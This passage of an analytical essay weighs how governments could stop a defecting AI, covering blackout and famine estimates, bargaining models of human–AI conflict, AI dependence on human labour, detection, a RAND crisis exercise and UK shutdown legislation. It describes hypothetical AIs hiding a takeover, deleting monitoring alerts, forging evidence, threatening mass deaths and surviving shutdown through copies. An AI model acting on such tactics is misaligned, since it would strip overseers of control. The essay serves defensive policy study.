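Wood's claim that Americans would miss the harvest and starve the following winter looks too simple, given a rough estimate of how much corn is in storage. American farmers grow about 380 million tonnes of corn a year, most of which goes to animals, fuel and exports. The whole crop contains enough energy to feed the population for about five years. After the harvest, much of it sits in bins on farms and at grain elevators. By late August, just before the next harvest, the remaining stock would last people six to eight months. Corn alone is a poor diet, but it would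 keep most people alive for that long.

Trucking enough corn to feed the whole country would take about 1% of the diesel that Americans normally use. A person needs a little under 600 grams of corn a day, so the country would need about 8,000 truckloads a day. The fuel estimate assumes that each truck makes a 2,000-kilometer round trip.

If most Americans starved within a year, it would be because nobody could organize those trucks. That might happen, because drivers would need to find fuel, avoid robbery and know where to go, and officials would have to plan without phones or computers. Cities would also need water long before they needed corn. These problems make it doubtful that the government would keep working, but it could prepare for them.

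A year-long national blackout would probably kill at least several million Americans. The commission's estimate of "tens of millions" is quite possible if order breaks down. The 90% figure requires nearly everything to fail at once and almost nobody to find a way around it.

### Farming after a global loss of industry

Grain stocks would help for about a year. If the whole world lost electricity and industry, farmers would also get no new supplies of fertilizer, pesticides or diesel.

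Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the effect on corn, rice, soybeans and wheat in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024). They built a statistical model of how yields around the world depend on the inputs farmers use, then reduced those inputs. In the first year, farmers ration the fertilizer, pesticides and fuel already in stock, and yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, the losses reach 35% to 48%. Some places in Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

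The model may overestimate how much food farmers could still grow. It is based on data from places where farmers are used to working with little fertilizer or machinery, and an Iowa farmer who suddenly lost both would not have the tools, animals or neighbors to farm that way. Yield is also measured per hectare, so it would not show the food lost if farmers without tractors planted fewer hectares.

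Even so, a loss of 35% to 48% need not starve the world. People directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat about 36%, and the rest goes mostly to biofuel and other industrial uses. If people ate the entire reduced harvest themselves, they would get roughly as many calories directly from crops as they do today.

That balance holds only for the world as a whole. Countries that import most of their grain would need ships, fuel, ports and sellers willing to export during a famine. Hundreds of millions of people could starve while others had enough.

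David Denkenberger, one of Moersdorf's coauthors, has spent years studying ways to feed people after such a disaster. Suggested measures include planting more land, growing more beans and other crops that add nitrogen to the soil, and making simple hand tools. People could also convert engines to run on gas from heated wood, as Europeans did with hundreds of thousands of vehicles in the Second World War. Most of these measures would work much better if people had printed instructions and stored some parts beforehand. They would also take months to spread, and people would depend on stocks until then.

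### What an internet shutdown costs

Internet shutdowns have been far less deadly than blackouts, as far as anyone knows. Researchers have mostly estimated their cost in money. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution calculated in 2016 that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries cost at least $2.4 billion over a year. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated the same year that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, and a moderately connected one would lose $6.6 million.

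At the lower rate, Iran's 88-day shutdown in 2026 would have cost about $5 billion. At the higher rate, a shutdown in the United States would cost about $800 million a day. That is only about 1% of the country's daily output, which is surely too low now that so many payments, deliveries and pharmacies depend on the internet. These estimates are also calculated from economic statistics, while the blackout studies counted deaths.

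Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for a shutdown, but past communication failures show how one could kill. When the Canadian company Rogers lost its network for a day in July 2022, some callers could not reach emergency services, and debit card payments failed across the country. In Puerto Rico, 8.8% of households in the most remote areas told Kishore and colleagues that they had been unable to reach 911 by phone. The Afghan nurse who sent for help by motorcycle could not phone for it either.

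Iran went almost three months without its international internet connections and had no mass starvation, which is good evidence that a country can survive losing them. But its domestic network was mostly working. If a government shut that down too, fuel depots, banks and water companies would have to work on paper, or by telephone if the telephones worked. The longest shutdowns of both domestic and international connections have lasted days or weeks. If power grid companies could not manage without their networks, an internet shutdown could cause a blackout.

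### Which options would be catastrophes themselves

The options can be ranked by how many people they would kill and how easily people could reverse them. The death tolls are rough estimates, and the regional figure uses the death rate from the four measured blackouts.

| Option | Likely deaths | How people could reverse it | Catastrophe in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to one data center | Few or none | Reconnect it within hours | No |
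| National internet shutdown for several days | Some, mainly from missed calls for help | Reconnect within hours or days | No |
| Blackout of a region of 30 million people for three days | About 900 | Restart the grid in a day or so, if nothing is broken | No |
| National blackout for a month or more | Hundreds of thousands at least, possibly millions | Slower every week | Yes |
| Global loss of electricity and industry | Hundreds of millions, possibly billions | Years of rebuilding, if it succeeds at all | Yes |

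The order could change in some cases. Cutting power to a data center that handles a country's emergency calls might kill more people than a short internet shutdown. A regional blackout would be worse in a Texas winter than in a Spanish spring. An internet shutdown lasting months would probably belong below the regional blackout in the table.

Severity rises most between a regional blackout and a national one, because outside help becomes scarce. How long the blackout lasts matters almost as much. Operators who switch off an undamaged grid can usually restart it, but the batteries that run the controls at substations last for hours or a few days. After that, crews have to visit each site with generators, and they need fuel, food and working radios to do it. A government that planned a three-day national blackout could therefore be unable to end it on the fourth day.

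A HEMP over a whole country could cause a national blackout. If EPRI's critics are right about transformers, the blackout would last long enough to kill millions. HEMPs over the whole world could cause the global loss in the last row, and no country would have working industry to help the others rebuild.

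## Whether threatening destruction would work

A government might benefit from a catastrophic option without using it, if the AI believed the government would. The nuclear powers have relied on such threats against each other for decades. But a threat succeeds only if the AI would rather make a deal than fight, and the AI could make threats of its own.

### The deals both sides would prefer to war

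Political scientists have a standard model of which deals two enemies would both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars destroy things. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand and skip the fighting. A full explanation of a war between rational enemies therefore has to show why they could not make a deal, as well as what each hoped to gain by fighting.

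Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI and humanity. He assumes AIs with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain. He treats each side as a single decision-maker, and the two sides are dividing resources both want, such as energy, land and computers. Goldstein measures the losses from war as the share of those resources that the fighting destroys. Fearon gives each side its own losses, which suits threats like a blackout better, since a blackout may hurt people much more than the AI.

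Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, people have a 0.3 chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 0.1. Then:

- fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to people
- fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI

People would prefer any share above 0.2 to war, and the AI would prefer any share above 0.6, which leaves up to 0.4 for people. Any deal that gives people between 0.2 and 0.4 is therefore better than war for both sides. The table keeps the human chance of winning at 0.3 and changes only the costs.

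| Cost of war to people | Cost of war to the AI | Least people would accept | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Nothing | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0.8 |

People would want a threat that increases only the AI's losses, such as a credible plan to disconnect its data centers while leaving everyone else's power on. In the example, if the AI's losses rose from 0.1 to 0.3, it would concede up to 0.6 instead of 0.4.

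A national blackout would do the opposite if the AI could keep running on its own generators. If the blackout raised the human cost to 0.5, fighting would be worth −0.2 to people, so they would do better to give up the whole prize. The AI would therefore have no reason to concede more than before. An option that fails the relative harm test in war is thus a poor threat too.

If war would ruin both sides, almost any deal is better for both than fighting. With both costs at 0.5, people could end up with a share anywhere from nothing to 0.8. The prospect of mutual ruin makes peace more likely, but the model does not determine who gets the better deal. That depends partly on which side can wait longer, which would help machines that can switch themselves off for a month.

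Fearon measures what each side loses by fighting a war relative to what it could gain by winning. Whether people would carry out a ruinous threat therefore depends partly on what they expect to happen if they surrender. They might accept even millions of deaths to avoid extinction, but the same deaths would seem pointless if they expected the AI to treat them well. An AI could therefore weaken a human threat by making its rule sound bearable, even without defending its data centers.

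#### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Deals can fail if both sides are optimistic. Suppose the AI puts the human chance of victory at 0.3, but people put it at 0.6. If war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake, people demand a share of at least 0.5 and the AI offers at most 0.4, so they fight. If the damage to the AI would be 0.3 instead, they could settle on a human share between 0.5 and 0.6. In general, a deal is possible if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the damage to both sides added together.

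Goldstein expects humans and AIs to differ widely in their estimates of who would win a war. Nobody can convert an AI's benchmark score into a chance of winning, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile tools. Leaders who believed this would be certain of winning and see no reason to bargain.

Talking might not settle a disagreement about who would win, because each side has reasons to bluff and to keep secrets. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

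People with a secret option would face the same difficulty. To threaten an AI with a shutoff switch it had missed, a government would have to convince the AI that the switch existed, and the AI could then look for it. The best threats use things the AI can know about but can't stop, such as a missile submarine at sea that it can't find.

### What an AI has to lose

Countries limit their wars partly because each has the same kinds of things to lose. Goldstein points out that a government may spare enemy cities to give the enemy a reason to spare its own. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and some of its data centers might be inside human cities. He suggests adapting an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. Humans could match each of their cities to a cluster of computers, so the AI would know which computers it would lose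 by attacking that city.

However, threatening a cluster of computers is weaker than threatening a city because, as the attacks on Amazon's data centers showed, computing work can move elsewhere if copies of the data exist. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. This would give people something to threaten. It would also give the AI the safe headquarters that Karnofsky thinks it would need to survive a shutdown, which seems a very large risk to take for a better bargaining position.

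Shulman told Patel that the threat of mutual destruction may deter AIs much less than it deters people. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI while training it, so the goals it ends up with are unlikely to depend much on any one copy surviving. A group of AIs trying to take over might be satisfied if some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild. Patel compared the AIs to worker ants that die readily to save their queen.

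This argument is convincing about the deletion of single copies, but it does not show that AIs would be indifferent to losing a war. An AI with any goals in the world needs machines to pursue them, so destroying those machines would set it back. Shulman himself thinks that AIs divided into rival factions might avoid ruinous fights, because a fight weakens both sides and helps the factions that stay out. People might therefore be able to deter some AIs by threatening to leave them weaker than their rivals.

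The equipment for rebuilding matters more than the number of AI copies. Shulman imagines a few remote facilities with tools that could make more tools and gradually rebuild an entire industrial economy. Once the AIs had such facilities, he argues, nothing would stop them from destroying everything else. In the example, no longer depending on the outside economy might cut the AI's loss in a war from 0.3 to 0.05, so the most it would concede would fall from 0.6 to 0.35. The AI might also fight harder, which would lower the human chance of winning and reduce the most it would concede even further. For now, such facilities aren't possible because making computer chips requires long supply chains.

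#### Threats from the AI

People, by contrast, are easy to threaten. Shulman argues that an AI with a weapon able to kill most of humanity would bargain as a superpower does. A government planning to destroy the server farms would have to consider that the AI had shown it could kill most people in that country and everywhere else. Shulman does not think the threat would be enough for the AI to take over the world, but it might hold off attacks long enough for the AI to build robots and factories that could survive without people.

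Patel objected that a government should choose to lose most of its population rather than lose power to the AI forever, since the AI's demands would obviously be steps toward taking over. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a chance to keep going, perhaps by catching up or accepting the AI's promises. Those promises might be true, but people would have no good way to check. Patel may be right about what is best for humanity in the long run, but Shulman's argument seems a better prediction of what frightened leaders would do.

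The AI could also bargain with countries separately. It could promise safety to countries that surrendered, or offer technology to countries that had fallen behind, and each would know that another might accept first. The bargaining model leaves this out because it treats each side as one player. If people could hurt the AI only by acting together, a deal with one large country might leave the rest unable to carry out the threat.

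#### What the AI would get for backing down

A threat to destroy an AI also has to come with a believable promise to spare it if it complies. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that punishing a misaligned AI for bad behavior would deter it very little if it already expected people to switch it off. The paper is about legal penalties, but the argument applies equally to bombs, because an AI that expects to be deleted whether it fights or gives in has nothing to gain by giving in.

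People would find it hard to convince the AI that it would survive if it surrendered. Salib and Goldstein note that a company gains by replacing an AI whose goals only partly match its own with a closer match. After a defection, a government would have far stronger reasons to delete the AI once it disarmed. The government might have to guarantee the AI's survival in a way that would be hard to reverse, and voters who had just lived through the defection might not accept that.

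Threats work more easily between governments. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a rival that backs down still governs its country.

### How much AI still needs people

Until AI becomes self-sufficient, people have one form of leverage they would not need to build. A war that killed most people would also kill the workers AI relies on to run power stations, repair servers and make chips. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots could fix power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

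Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR and whose estimates Karnofsky used, has tried to define when this dependence would end. In January 2026, Cotra described a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain their buildings and power supply just to keep running. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new power plants.

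An AI that knew how to run a power station would still depend on people if nobody had given it the robots to do the work. Cotra expects companies to supply the robots quickly once AIs can use them, because automation would make AI production faster and cheaper. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

#### The case for a long wait

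In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Lee bases much of his case on how slowly robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he watched a company's sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked fine, and the company has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labor and thin profits held them back, though he isn't sure exactly why. Humanoid robots have to do much harder work. They lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, and they wear out quickly, whereas a person can work for decades.

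He also expects companies to keep people for the last part of most jobs. It is often cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to buy a robot that can walk. Machines might do 99% of the work, but people would do the remaining 1% in places all over the world. If an AI needed a mineral from Chile, a person would have to be at the mine.

Some of the knowledge needed to make chips is hard to write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know unwritten details, such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong.

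#### The case for a short one

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make the same bodies much more useful. Chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so companies have a strong reason to train AIs on the work of their most experienced staff. A capable AI could also learn a job nobody had trained it for by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. She also thinks very capable AIs might invent a replacement for today's industry that does not need many robots.

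Lee's point about the length of supply chains is the strongest in the debate. It explains why one successful automated factory would not end AI's need for people. His examples are weaker evidence about how fast robots could improve, because the AIs that ran those robots could not help design better ones. Both sides agree that, as of late 2026, AI still depends on human labor.

#### Who could use this leverage

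Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Thirty million would be about 0.4% of the world's population. These workers therefore hold most of the leverage, and an AI that could keep them fed, paid and frightened might not need to bargain with anyone else.

How quickly a strike hurt the AI would also depend on who joined it. If power station crews walked out, many data centers would be in trouble within days, but so would hospitals. If only the chip factories stopped, people would suffer much less, but the AI could go on using the chips it had. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and none were replaced, it would still have about half of them after six or seven years. A strike by the technicians who repair servers and cooling equipment would fall somewhere in between, and it would do better on the relative harm test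 than a blackout.

These workers, like the drivers who supply a drone unit, would have to know whom they were serving. A reader of Lee's newsletter pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already pick and pack whatever the computer assigns them.

The number of workers matters because a large group is harder to control. Cotra asked whether a civilization of AIs and millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people to do the remaining jobs. Lee thought that number was far too low. If thousands were enough, the AIs could recruit them by bribing, threatening or persuading a tiny minority, and a strike by everyone else would achieve nothing.

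Cotra describes the decline in stages in an essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She assumes that AI production today would stop entirely if people stopped working. At a stage she calls adequacy, machines could just barely keep it going without people. At parity, removing the AIs would slow production more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed production up, because they would only be in the way. The threat of a strike would therefore weaken until a strike was welcome. The early stages would also be hard to see, because nobody is likely to hand over an industry to machines that can barely run it.

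#### Keeping people alive and leaving them in charge

An AI's need for human workers protects people's lives better than their power. According to The Sociable, a 2025 RAND study listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to survive without human maintainers. Vermeer, who worked on the study, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing extinction would be harder than many people believe.

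But an AI could take control long before then. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could rule the world securely while still depending on people for important physical work. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that such an AI could wait, keeping people working until it no longer needed them, so its dependence might only delay the worst outcome.

One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. The reader argued that inspectors could recognize a dexterous robot more easily than they could detect an ordinary one secretly taking orders over a network. The ban would be very expensive, and it would have to be worldwide, because a country that ignored it could gain a great advantage. But it would let people threaten to stop maintaining the computers, which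 they could do without destroying anything.

### Why promises would be hard to trust

If people's leverage is shrinking, a deal that is fair today may not stay fair. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides can agree about who is stronger and prefer a deal to war, but the side gaining strength cannot prove that it will keep its word later. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way.

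The earlier example can show how if the two sides divide the prize again every decade for a century. People now have a 0.3 chance of winning a war, which would settle who gets the prize for all ten decades. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything at stake by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth two decades of the whole prize to people, because their chance of winning is worth three decades and their losses from the war equal one.

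Suppose that after the first decade people's chance of winning falls to 0.05, and a war would cost the AI only 0.05. The AI would then never need to concede more than 0.1. Even if it gave people everything in the first decade, they could count on only 0.1 in each of the other nine, the equivalent of having everything for 1.9 decades. That is less than the 2 decades they could expect by fighting at once.

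A permanent human share of 0.3 would be better for both sides than a war. People would get the equivalent of three decades instead of two, and the AI would get seven instead of an expected six. They would still fight, because nothing would make the AI keep giving people 0.3 once it had grown stronger.

Acting early is tempting only while people can do it without ruining themselves. If they would lose half of everything at stake in a war, fighting in the first decade would be worth −2, and even a poor deal would be better. If people had only blackouts and nuclear weapons left, an AI could gain power in steps too small for any one of them to justify a catastrophe. People who could still disconnect data centers with little harm to themselves would be more dangerous to the AI, and it would have more reason to attack them first.

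Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a rapid shift. AI systems improve, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers give them more data and computing power, and AIs may also speed up their own improvement. He notes that a slow shift would be safer because the two sides might be able to adjust the deal along the way.

#### Deals that change who is stronger

People could try to bargain over the shift in power itself, by demanding that the AI stop improving or accept an off switch they could trust. Goldstein argues that such bargains are unusually difficult because each concession changes the balance of power on which the deal depends. People could use a working off switch to demand more from the AI, and an AI allowed to improve a little would be slightly stronger in the next round of bargaining. Fearon found the same problem in disputes over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights,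 where whoever holds the high ground gains an advantage in the next war.

#### The advantage of striking first

Peace is harder to keep when a surprise attack gives either side an advantage. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can safely turn around. Humans and an AI could be in a similar position, because a sudden shutdown could catch the AI before it spread its copies, and a sudden attack by the AI could kill the crews who would carry out the shutdown.

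Suppose people would have a 0.4 chance of winning if they attacked first but only 0.2 if the AI did, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting. People would need a share of at least 0.3 to hold back. The AI could expect 0.7 by striking first, so it would concede at most 0.3. The two sides could then agree only on 0.3, and with any larger advantage to the attacker no deal would hold. With the original odds, raising the AI's losses from war to 0.3 would allow any deal that gave people between 0.3 and 0.5.

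Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often starts wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage does more harm by leaving less room for a settlement when there is already a dispute. His argument is less reassuring for an AI and a government in the middle of a defection, because they would already have a very serious dispute and no such years of peace behind them.

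#### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. They chose these numbers only to show how the outcomes rank. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, a pattern known as the prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think that trade could give both sides a reason not to attack.

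One proposal is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. People might give an AI computing time in exchange for a cure for a disease, for example, and billions of small deals like this could eventually be worth more to both sides than a victory that ended the trade. No court could enforce a simple promise between the two sides not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

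Fearon's example of gunslingers seems to be a problem for this idea. He argues that repeated dealings cannot keep gunslingers honest, since a dead man cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade changes what each side wants by making a living partner worth more than a dead one. Their answer works only if the AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking their land, energy and computers.

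Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even to AIs that were better than them at everything. An AI's time might become so valuable that the AI would pay people to do the jobs at which its advantage was smallest. But people worth hiring might still not be worth keeping alive if the resources that support a person could run machines that do more. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power and accept that a much stronger one might need nothing from people.

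Trade would therefore be least reliable when people had the least power to defend themselves. While they still have leverage, they would do better to demand things they can check and keep, such as human crews at power stations and human control of the switches, than to demand promises about how an AI will treat them once it no longer needs them.

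## Recognizing the defection and deciding in time

Human crews at power stations can help only if someone tells them to cut the power before it is too late. First, someone has to notice that AI systems have stopped obeying, work out that they are causing the trouble, and persuade the people in charge to act. Meanwhile, an AI can copy itself or build weapons, and the people in charge may be relying on reports it wrote.

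### Noticing when the reports look good

The hidden loss of hard power that Shulman described to Patel could look like success, with AIs seeming to end diseases and strengthen the armed forces, and developers believing they had made the AIs safe. AIs that had taken over the giant server farms would have good reason to hide it, because people know where those buildings are and would keep supplying them with chips and electricity.

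Intruders much less capable than an AI that runs an army have stayed hidden for weeks. Criminals entered the Irish health service's computers in March 2021 and spent eight weeks there before locking the files. A review by the accounting firm PwC found that antivirus software had detected some of their tools within two weeks, but nobody acted on the warning. An AI that ran the monitoring software could delete such a warning.

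People would need evidence that never passes through a computer the AI can alter. An inspector can read the electricity meter outside a data center or count the drones in a hangar, then compare the result with official records. Most mismatches would be clerical errors, but a large one would be worth investigating.

Commanders could also test obedience by ordering the AI to land a tenth of its drones and let soldiers remove the batteries. A refusal would warn them, and an AI that obeyed would have fewer drones to defect with. A country at war could seldom spare that many drones, but ordering a practice mission instead would reveal little, because an AI waiting for a better moment to defect would obey.

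Britain is trying to rely less on AI companies' assurances. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, says that government scientists are testing the newest models and that Britain will explore how special hardware could help verify claims about AI systems. But the government also relies on AI for its own security. Two pilot programs used it to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments' software. This probably makes Britain safer in late 2026, when ordinary hackers are the more likely threat, but it also gives AI a role in maintaining software that people might need to detect a defection.

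A bill now before the British Parliament would make data centers and other technology providers report serious incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them and send a fuller account within 72. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the duty would cover security failures that have not yet disrupted any service. That could help with a quiet defection, but only after the company realizes something is wrong.

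Even obvious trouble can be hard to interpret. When a registry's mistake disrupted Germany's .de addresses in May 2026, people whose email and apps stopped working could easily have suspected an attack. People could just as easily mistake the first days of a defection for an ordinary fault.

### What officials wanted to do in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the results of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times in 2025 to see how officials might respond to such a crisis. The 50 players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

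In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

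The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week might rule out the right response a week later.

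The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of essential services and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive or disruptive steps.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and many of the robots might have been made abroad. Some players thought that a shutdown switch would have to be a physical part of each machine. In the second turn, every group also wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

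Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed for any of these plans. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others feared that these civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise is useful evidence about what officials would want to know, but weak evidence about what would work. The AI agents followed a script, so they could not respond to the players' plans. Players had no time to prepare, and RAND's analysts decided afterward which points in the notes mattered most. The groups also discussed sending forces to the Taiwan Strait, which a government could not do if those forces had defected.

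The biggest simplification was that RAND told the players who was responsible. In a real defection, governments might never confirm this, or the AI might forge evidence against another country. After hackers cut the power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but the US Justice Department did not charge the Russian officers it held responsible until October 2020. Governments can act on much less proof than a prosecutor needs, so they could act within a week. But in that time, one data center fiber line could carry about 750 copies of an AI's weights at the speed given earlier.

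Officials who knew the facts might still disagree about how to interpret them. Shulman expects governments to hear conflicting advice from leading AI researchers. He told Patel that a security official who cared only about staying ahead of rivals might promote the experts who say there is nothing to worry about. He was talking about safety rules for developing AI, but the same official might also help decide whether to switch off the army.

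### Legal powers to shut down AI

Staff at a data center might refuse to shut it down on suspicion alone, because a shutdown would break contracts and could hurt customers. A law can specify in advance who may order a shutdown and protect the people who carry it out.

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, proposed such a power for Britain in September 2026. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centers if they threatened national security. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A similar clause had already come before the House of Commons. *Alex Sobel's amendment* describes "last-resort powers" for "an AI security or operational emergency". According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill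 switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the MPs behind the proposal intended it for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

The government at first resisted singling out AI in the bill. In February, a minister urged an MP to drop amendments about AI risks because the bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). By September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could protect against loss of control, for example by having companies report near misses.

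The UK government proposed its own AI amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to come later. That would be more useful for preventing a second defection than for stopping one already under way.

Amendments the government proposed in August might do more in an emergency. They would let a minister order a company that provides an essential service to disable or remove a supplier's products if these put national security at risk. A minister could perhaps use this power to make a power company stop using an AI system. In urgent cases, ministers could extend the power to more companies before Parliament voted (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). The extension would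 lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved it.

The bill is not yet law. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that it entered the Commons on November 12, 2025, and passed its final reading there on June 16, 2026. Business Quarter reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the Lords will take up the bill again on December 7. Parliament can move much faster in an emergency. In 2020 it passed a long coronavirus law in less than a week, but even that is a long time to wait if the AI is already copying itself.

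A British shutdown order would have little effect on an AI running on foreign computers, though restricting access to the AI might help. Even in Britain, the order would work only if the people carrying it out could still reach the switches.

### Misuse and false alarms

A government could misuse a power to shut down AI, just as Iran's government cut the internet during mass protests. Ministers might declare an emergency to shut down a service that their critics relied on. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that under the August amendments ministers could forbid a company to discuss an order it had received. They would have to publish a notice naming that company, but not the supplier whose products they were blocking. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the October amendment would give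 the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

Some secrecy makes sense, because announcing a shutdown in advance could warn the AI, but an order doesn't need to stay secret for months. Clement-Jones also proposed limits on ministers, including an appeal to a tribunal against penalties under the bill. A shutdown law could similarly let a minister act at once but require a judge to review the order within days and Parliament to approve any extension. These limits would not stop a determined government from abusing the power, but they would make long or hidden abuse harder.

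Honest mistakes are a separate problem, because real defections would be rare and false alarms might be more frequent. Suppose the chance of a defection is 1% a year, and a warning system would catch nine out of ten defections but also give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about one alarm in 40 would then be real. Suppose people can also check independently, such as by sending someone to look, and each check confirms nine out of ten real defections but also wrongly confirms one in 20 false alarms.

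| Evidence so far | Chance that the defection is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 2% |
| One independent check agrees | 31% |
| Two independent checks agree | 89% |

These figures are invented, but they suggest matching the response to the evidence. After one alarm, a government could reasonably disconnect a suspect data center for a few hours, because this would be reversible and do little harm. A national blackout would be indefensible at that point, because at the death rate measured in past blackouts, it would kill about 3,400 Americans a day, almost certainly for nothing.

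The checks are this useful only if they are independent of one another. In November 1979, screens at the American air defense headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the warning within minutes. If one AI had run both the headquarters and the stations, it could have made their reports match.

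An AI could also raise false alarms on purpose, either to trick people into shutting down a different AI that was still helping them or to keep the alarms coming until people stopped responding to them.

Switching off an AI-operated army by mistake could be dangerous, since a hostile neighbor might attack before people got it working again. Players in RAND's exercise asked for ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis. To limit this risk, a government could switch off a few units at a time, but if the AI really had defected, it would still control the rest.

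### Running essential services by hand

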